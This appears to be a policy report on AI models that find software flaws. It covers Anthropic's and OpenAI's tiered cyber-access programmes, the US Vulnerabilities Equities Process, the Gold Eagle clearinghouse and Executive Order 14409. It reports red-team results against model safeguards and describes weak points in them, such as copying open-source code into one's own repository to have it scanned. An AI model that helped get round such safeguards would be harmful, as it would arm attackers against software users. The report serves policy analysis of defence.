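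Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests fixes, used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. The head start therefore mainly helped organisations with spare staff. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for critical infrastructure operators.

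### Sorting requests from attackers and defenders

Anthropic could not withhold its best models from ordinary customers for long without losing sales. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as the same model as the new Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. The system passes certain requests about hacking to an older, less capable model.

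Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, including some that is legitimate. Users can still ask for code reviews, repairs to known flaws and searches for flaws in code they own. Anyone who needs more must apply, and Anthropic decides what to allow by checking the applicant's identity, work and security controls. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into this programme and set up three levels of access.

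Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how the levels performed in a test of Claude Opus 5.5. The model had five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage hacking operations.

| Access | Who may have it | Permitted work | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Any customer | Code review, patching, finding flaws in one's own code | All 50 attempts blocked at the first request |
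| Defense | Security teams, maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also malware analysis, incident investigation and confirming vulnerabilities | 46 blocked, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organisations vetted with the US government | Also tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | 67.6% success with no safeguards |

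The Defense result is good but imperfect. The safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts and the other 4 all succeeded, so the protection came entirely from blocking. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 2 to 19%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the model tried each operation five times.

The safeguards made no measurable difference at the Red Team level, where the result was 34 of 50, or 68%. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but the test did not trigger those blocks. Otherwise, Anthropic relies on checking the organisation, securing its accounts, limiting it to systems it has permission to test, and watching for abuse. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login would have a model almost as useful as an unrestricted one until the abuse was noticed.

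To monitor use of its Mythos models, Anthropic normally keeps data from them for thirty days. Security teams may be reluctant to leave a record of their own unpatched flaws with another company. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on their own systems while it runs automated checks there.

A developer can also restrict what the user gets back. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan a codebase and suggest patches, but cannot instruct the model directly. This means the customer cannot ask it to turn a finding into an exploit. This is probably the best arrangement for a small company that wants its software fixed and has no one qualified to run penetration tests. It protects open-source software less well, because an attacker can copy the code into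 their own repository and have it scanned, and a list of flaws is useful to them even without exploits.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the release of Astra

OpenAI also checks people's identities and work before relaxing its safeguards. By June 2026 it was vetting researchers and organisations that wanted models for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August it split its Daybreak programme for security professionals into two tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* calls the tiers Blue and Red and reports that approved users could get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse requests for help with authorised vulnerability research. The more advanced model was for the higher tier, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity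 model*.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI wanted to sell it for general use. On 1 September OpenAI designated it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own risk framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests, and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary customers much more and earns the developer more, but it fails if someone finds a way round the safeguards. Anthropic took the same risk with Fable 5.

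On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. It also gives two accounts of the model's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch described patches for 948 "potential issues" at a cost of $1.2 million. These are very different achievements, because a potential issue may turn out to be harmless.

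Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse equipped than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The complaint is fair when the open-weight model is nearly as good. Loosening the limits for everyone would help the attackers too, so faster vetting seems the better remedy.

### Objections to selective release

The launch partners included several of the world's richest companies, which could have paid for the model and already had large security teams. Anthropic chose them because so many other organisations depend on their software. When Microsoft or Google repairs a flaw in Windows or Chrome, a small hospital that uses the software is protected from that flaw once it installs the update. That justifies early access for the two companies, but it doesn't explain why they needed free credits. The Linux Foundation's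 *Introducing Project Glasswing* defended the project as a way to give advanced tools to open-source maintainers who would otherwise face a flood of AI-discovered flaws. The maintainers did receive tools and some money, but they also received so many reports that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Small operators and America's allies got access later. The June expansion brought in more countries, and the October programme opened the Defense level to critical infrastructure operators, smaller security firms and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Prices had also fallen by November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a price about two-thirds below that of Mythos Preview. Allies have the stronger complaint, because American officials gained a say in who could use the strongest models. When the government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored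 access for "a set of US organizations". A European power grid operator that wants Specialized access must now satisfy both an American company and the American government.

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Any limited release required the companies to choose who got access, and in April no government had a process for choosing. That excuse becomes weaker as the programmes become permanent. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run such work. Its October programme still left most decisions with Anthropic and shared those on the top level with the US government. Publishing the reasons for refusals and allowing appeals would be an easy improvement and would give attackers nothing useful.

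Anthropic also stood to gain from the alarm, because announcing a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, particularly when outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. The June expansion followed a confidential filing to sell shares to the public and a funding round that valued the company at almost $1 trillion. But Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, and Mozilla's repairs and UK AISI's tests supported its central claim. The publicity motive is a reason for more doubt about Anthropic's totals and severity ratings than about that claim, because the company compiled those figures itself and outsiders have been able to check them only in part.

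## Who learns of the software flaws that models find

Anthropic's Glasswing partners looked for flaws to repair them. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can report it to the maker or keep it secret and use it to read a foreign government's files. The NSA faces this conflict internally because it is responsible for both protecting US national security systems and collecting foreign intelligence.

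The best argument for keeping some flaws secret is that certain targets cannot be reached any other way. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) recounts the case made by Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and formerly head of the NSA's main hacking unit. He wrote that the government might need some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

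### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It let an intruder run code on another machine without a password. According to press accounts, the agency used it for more than five years.

In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's secret attack tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). It published one of them, EternalBlue, in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and copied itself to other machines. The American and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. WannaCry infected more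 than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The destructive NotPetya attack also spread through a Windows flaw that year, according to the security company Flashpoint (2017).

The NSA was only partly to blame for WannaCry, since the victims had had about two months to install the patch. But they would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw to Microsoft earlier. An agency that keeps a flaw secret runs the risk that someone else will find it or steal it.

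### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or withhold it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are different agencies' interests in the flaw. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that in the early years only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did so internally.

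The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017 amid concern about the lost hacking tools, according to The Washington Times (2017). The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. It favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

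An agency that learns of such a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to object. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Energy, Treasury and Commerce. If the board votes to disclose the flaw, the agency normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. The board reviews any flaw it votes to withhold every year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting it.

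The charter lists the questions the board should weigh. Some concern defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to learn of the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. Others concern spying: how useful the flaw is, whether the agency has another way to reach the same target, and whether disclosure would reveal the agency's methods. The board also considers the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners. The charter gives no formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate these risks, because they cannot tell how many other products contain their code.

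Two exceptions weaken the process. The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. Zero Day explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The first exception can therefore exempt the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have, and those flaws most need a patch.

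Officials have said that agencies disclose more than 90% of reviewed flaws. The only published count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which says that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had withheld the other 10 in earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 were later patched, although Congress asked for that number.

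The appendix omits the number of flaws withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate the disclosure rate. They can make a rough estimate by assuming that the stock of withheld flaws stayed constant. The board would then have withheld about 10 new flaws to replace the 10 it released, and disclosed 29 of 39 new submissions, or 74%. The official figure could still be correct if it counts flaws that the board releases later, or if 2023 was an unusual year. Congress requires the annual count by law, but the rest of the process is policy, which a president can change. The administration must notify the intelligence committees of any change.

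### When flaws arrive in bulk

Glasswing and Anthropic's own scans found 33,000 serious flaws. If an agency with a model like Mythos Preview sent the board 1% as many, the board would have 330 cases, more than eight times the number of disclosures in 2023. A committee of a dozen agencies cannot debate each one. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the process must change to handle the number of AI-discovered flaws.

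Models also change the value of keeping a flaw secret. Suppose a withheld flaw has the same chance *r* each year of being discovered by an outsider or fixed by accident. It then lasts 1/*r* years on average. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more, which corresponds to an *r* of about 14% or less. If widespread scanning with AI raised *r* to 50%, the average would fall to two years. This would strengthen the case for disclosure, because the agency would lose its tool sooner and the public would face a greater risk that a criminal or a hostile state found the flaw first.

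But models also make flaws easier to replace. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article, predicts that defenders will patch flaws that agencies have exploited for years and that every serious intelligence service will use AI to find new ones. It also claims that some of Mythos Preview's discoveries were exploits built by governments, but offers no evidence for this. The prediction about replacements is more convincing. An agency that can find a new flaw every week has less reason to keep an old one secret, but it may hold more of them at any one time. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, told Zero Day he could imagine the administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them.

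### Three routes to a patch

A flaw that a model has found can reach the software's maker by several routes, and the rules differ for each.

**The AI developer tells the software's maker.** The VEP binds only the government, and no general American law obliges a private company to report a flaw it has found in someone else's software. Reporting instead follows a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the maker prepares a patch. This period of secrecy is called an embargo. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the labels that security teams use to mark who may see a report, from named recipients only to anyone. The labels have no legal force, and in October 2026 at least two embargoes were broken within a week. In one case, someone posted a batch of Linux kernel flaws to a public mailing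 list instead of the private one.

AI makes a broken embargo more dangerous, because attackers can now turn published details into an exploit within hours. It also makes embargoes seem less useful. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo. That would be reasonable for flaws that any public model can find, but riskier for flaws that only a restricted model can find, because an embargo on those may still protect users.

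ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with two former officials, one of whom advises Anthropic, presents Glasswing as an attempt at a private-sector equities process. The comparison is partly right, because Anthropic decided who would first learn of dangerous flaws. But a company that does not spy has no operational reason to leave a flaw open, so its decisions mostly concern timing and access.

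When an agency uses a developer's model to find a new software flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) applies because the government has learned of the flaw. The developer has no seat on the VEP's review board, and may never hear of the discovery if the agency runs the model on a classified network. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, envisages up to 30 days of government access to the most capable hacking models before other partners receive them, but it has no rule about flaws that officials find in that time. A developer could ask for such a rule in its access agreement, but it should word any non-disclosure clause carefully, since a broad one might give the agency an argument for skipping the VEP review.

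**The developer tells the government first.** American law does not require this, but China has a similar rule. Since 2021, makers of network products there have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In the United States, the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) seems to cover flaws that a company volunteers, so an intelligence agency could in principle argue for keeping such a flaw secret. The developer can largely prevent this by telling the software's maker at the same time.

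### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directed the treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, after consulting the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. This would be an official place to send such reports, and AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to "deconflict" scanning, so that teams didn't unknowingly search the same code. It was also to find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

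Senator Mark Warner objected the next day that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials promised that a team of government and industry engineers would sort and fix flaws. The White House would not name the companies taking part, describing them only as open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies.

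In August, CISA and the Treasury released the software that handles incoming reports. It screens out duplicates and checks whether a report meets the standards for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. If a report passes, a case is opened in VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where analysts at the CERT Coordination Center work with the maker of the flawed software. CISA presented this as a supplement to private disclosure.

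The government does not appear to have published any results by December 2026, such as how many flaws Gold Eagle had validated or how much faster software makers had patched them. Gold Eagle's membership was still largely unknown. Moussouris had warned in August that without a baseline "nobody will ever know if this helped".

In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris doubts that deconfliction will achieve much, because researchers outside the scheme will go on scanning whatever they like. She sees a more realistic gain in coordinating the agencies' own scans. Even that may be difficult, since an intelligence agency that reveals which program it is examining may also reveal whom it wants to spy on.

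She also warns that a database of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. This objection is serious, because the Shadow Brokers' leak of EternalBlue showed that even the NSA could lose such a collection. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting technical details once the maker has confirmed a flaw. Compulsory membership, which Warner seemed to favour, would make the collection larger.

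Companies have other reasons to hesitate. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley says firms should consider liability and confidentiality before joining. Rival schemes also exist, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from the security firm Chainguard.

### The load on maintainers

Open-source maintainers have the most to gain from a good way to filter vulnerability reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes a flood of poor reports, and curl has stopped paying rewards for them. Luta Security says people still do most of the validation and repair. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the worry about validation is out of date because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones.

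Both may be right, since a company with a strong model can check its own findings while a volunteer must still read whatever strangers send. But even with better validation, someone would have to write the patches, and maintainers were already far behind on those. Gold Eagle would help most if its engineers wrote fixes that maintainers could accept, and if it told hospitals and utilities which patches to install first. Lorenc calls telling people what action to take "a really important role for the government".

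Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that reports could wait for weeks or months without more money.

### Should defence and offence be separate?

A company that reports a flaw wants to know that nobody in government will exploit it before the patch arrives, which is the practical argument for giving defence to an agency that does no spying. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding firm Corridor, argues that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress made responsible for warning the public about flaws, instead of putting the Treasury in charge. Moussouris adds that researchers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. By then, however, CISA had lost staff and partnerships. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White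 House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

Separating the offensive and defensive missions would also make disagreements between them easier to see. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public cannot learn how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones on the VEP board. When the NSA has both missions, it may settle such disagreements internally before it votes.

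In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016, then created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. France keeps its cyber defence agency separate from its foreign intelligence service, while Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ.

The argument against separation is that attack and defence require the same knowledge. Someone who breaks into networks for a living knows which flaws matter, and an agency that watches foreign hackers can see which ones they are using. Skilled people are also scarce, and a purely defensive agency may struggle to recruit them. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, which a separate defensive agency might never have found, and Microsoft patched it.

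Models weaken the part of this argument about scarce skill, because CISA or the CERT Coordination Center could now find many flaws with a developer's model and a small staff. But a defensive agency would still need the NSA's intelligence about what foreign hackers are planning. A rule on how agencies use reported flaws would therefore probably do more good than a reorganisation. The government could promise that no agency will exploit a flaw reported through Gold Eagle, and let an inspector general check the records. The NSA could then keep its experts together and still use flaws it found itself, subject to the VEP, and companies would have a better reason to report what their models find.

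## The US executive order of June 2026 and its voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Until that spring, his administration had mostly opposed new checks on AI developers. One paragraph of the order covers the clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 sets out how the government can examine the AI models most capable of hacking before others outside the developer use them.

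### From Mythos to the signing

Around the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, met technology companies, security firms and trade groups to discuss models like Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also considering having the Pentagon lead safety tests of the models that federal, state and local governments use. There was talk of a broader "FDA for AI", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can be sold. On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

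The government also wanted to use Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic had planned to give another 70 organisations access, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed the plan, citing national security. The White House also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, a concern any large customer could have raised.

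Some critics thought a new checkpoint was unnecessary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out in May that CAISI already tested models by agreement. It endorsed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would have made government review of frontier models compulsory. The version that reached the president in May made the review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model.

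Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had persuaded the White House to drop it. They found allies in the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. OpenAI supported the order. Musk's company, xAI, had signed one of the CAISI agreements two weeks earlier, so he evidently objected to something in the plan other than model testing. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

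*Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described the postponement as indefinite, but it lasted twelve days. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, the order Trump signed on 2 June was almost the same as the leaked May text, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The shorter review was a win for the order's opponents because it reduced the delay for developers, but the officials who wanted the tests kept nearly everything else.

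### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a test and a procedure for using it. The treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA share the main responsibility. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, even though CAISI had more experience testing unreleased models than any other American agency.

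The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

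Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive it early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which makes the government the first of the partners, although press reports often described the 30 days as the period before a model's release. Ordinary customers may wait much longer. Anthropic released a public version of its Mythos-class models about two months after the first partners received Mythos Preview. If a developer gave the government 30 days with a model and then gave its partners the same two months, the public would get it about three months after the government did. The order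 doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, and it doesn't give the government power to extend its 30 days.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that officials were to settle the details later, including how to protect developers' trade secrets and model parameters.

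The requirements on "use" could be the most important of these, because the NSA is also a spy agency. A strict rule would let its staff test a model during the 30 days but not use it to find flaws for spying. The order itself contains no such rule. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directed the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore has to judge how dangerous a model is while also trying to obtain it.

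Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory system of licences, permits or clearance for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as their legal basis for requiring a licence. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars such a system, which overstates what the clause does. Section 5 preserves any powers the agencies have under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against two of Anthropic's models.

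Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have created a licensing system by this order in any case, because he cited no statute that would allow one. If so, the clause did not limit any power that Trump had.

### What the order leaves out

The order does not say what a model must be able to do to count as covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares this with export control, where the government has published thresholds for decades while keeping its methods of assessment secret. In 1992, for example, a software company could check its product against the 40-bit limit on encryption keys. De Mooy suggests that officials could similarly publish the level of automated hacking that triggers a review and keep the tests themselves classified. This would reveal little to foreign governments, which can already read UK AISI's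 detailed accounts of what the same models can do.

Developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on test questions they have never seen. This is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not the pass mark, which developers could know without seeing the questions.

The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It states that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but almost any large company could claim to serve one of those purposes. The order provides no way for a company to challenge a decision that it is unsuitable, or for a developer to challenge the NSA director's finding that a model is covered. Section 5 adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

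The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. Suppose the NSA finds on day 20 that a model can hack into power stations and that its safeguards are easy to remove. The developer could still release the model on day 31. To prevent the release, officials would have to persuade the developer to wait or use another law, and the order does not specify which results would lead them to do either.

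Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would fall outside section 3. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap because they also cover biological and chemical risks. A developer might reasonably ask why it should deal with two sets of government testers.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which bodies should do the technical work and with what resources.

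### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month and had expected that it might need to stagger the release. On 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the model would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, The Information reported. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

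Altman may also have faced firmer pressure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. Lutnick's department had imposed export controls on Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, so Altman would have had good reason to take such a warning seriously.

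OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. About 20 companies received the model, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI used milder language in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were. Axios adds that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

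OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version of the model, came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's code engine. Sol had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and produced some components of an attack, but had not assembled a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol was below the Critical level in its risk framework. The government may have reached a different view, but it has not published its reasons for the request.

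The company complied but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits for the time being because it thought they were the surest way to a broad release within weeks and hoped to help the administration design a repeatable process.

CAISI tested the model during the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*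 (2026) again attributed the staggered rollout to the government's request.

The restriction had lasted thirteen days. That is a short delay for a product that took many months to build, and OpenAI used some of the time to find out whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. But the thirteen days came on top of a month of previews, which suggests that officials may find a 30-day limit too short when a model worries them. (The previews included meetings, so officials may have had much less than a month with the model itself.)

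### A framework known only to its participants

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It did not release the text or say when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials said they were now talking to many more companies.

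Officials went through the framework with industry staff the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details, and that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained. Nvidia employees attended, and the discussion included open-source models. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those present. An article reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists six participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The government does not appear to have published its own list.

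The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House chose to keep the framework private anyway, and an official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" it just because it was unclassified. Some of its contents, such as the arrangements for storing a model's parameters, could help an attacker, but the length of the review, the criteria for partners and the procedure for disagreements could not.

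Foreign governments were also unsure how the framework applied to them. Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with them. It evidently did not prevent all such sharing, since UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November. British ministers would still find it hard to rely on that access without knowing the terms on which an American company could provide it.

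At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), but did not say which companies were taking part. "All" sounds much broader than Section 3, which envisages 30 days of access only for covered models, but the deputy director may have meant only that the NSA must test every model to find out which are covered. If so, the agency was asking for a brief look at every new model and a longer one at a few, a distinction developers would want in writing.

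As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model. The order does not require publication, so the NSA's director may have designated several without announcing it. It is unclear how the framework affected GPT-6 Astra and the other strong models that followed GPT-5.6, or whether any developer declined to submit a model.

The NSA and developers were still cooperating in some form. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director published a joint statement on cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some codes now in use. The agencies assessed these with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the codes. Companies will therefore bring the government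 some very sensitive findings, though it is unclear whether they did so here under the framework. A White House meeting with six companies on 3 December, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concerned a separate agreement, the September accord.

### When joining pays

A developer considering the framework has to compare several uncertain gains and losses. Let *B* be the value of the help it receives, such as classified testing and warnings about attackers. Joining may also reduce the chance that the government later forces the model off the market. Let *p* be that reduction and *L* the cost of a forced withdrawal. On the other side, let *C* be the cost of the delay, *q* the chance that the model or its secrets leak from the government, and *K* the cost of a leak. On these terms alone, joining pays if

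*B* + *pL* > *C* + *qK*.

This extends the earlier inequality for the shadow of hierarchy, but here *p* is itself the difference between two probabilities, and *q* concerns leaks.

In this invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, the government's help is worth 60 and a forced withdrawal would cost 2,000. Joining lowers a developer's chance of withdrawal from 8% to 2%, so *p* is 0.06 and *pL* is 120. A 30-day delay costs 150, and a 1% chance of a leak that would cost 2,000 adds 20.

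| Situation | *B* + *pL* | *C* + *qK* | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window | 60 + 120 = 180 | 150 + 20 = 170 | Yes, narrowly |
| 90-day window | 60 + 120 = 180 | 450 + 20 = 470 | No |
| 30-day window, no threat of withdrawal | 60 + 0 = 60 | 150 + 20 = 170 | No |
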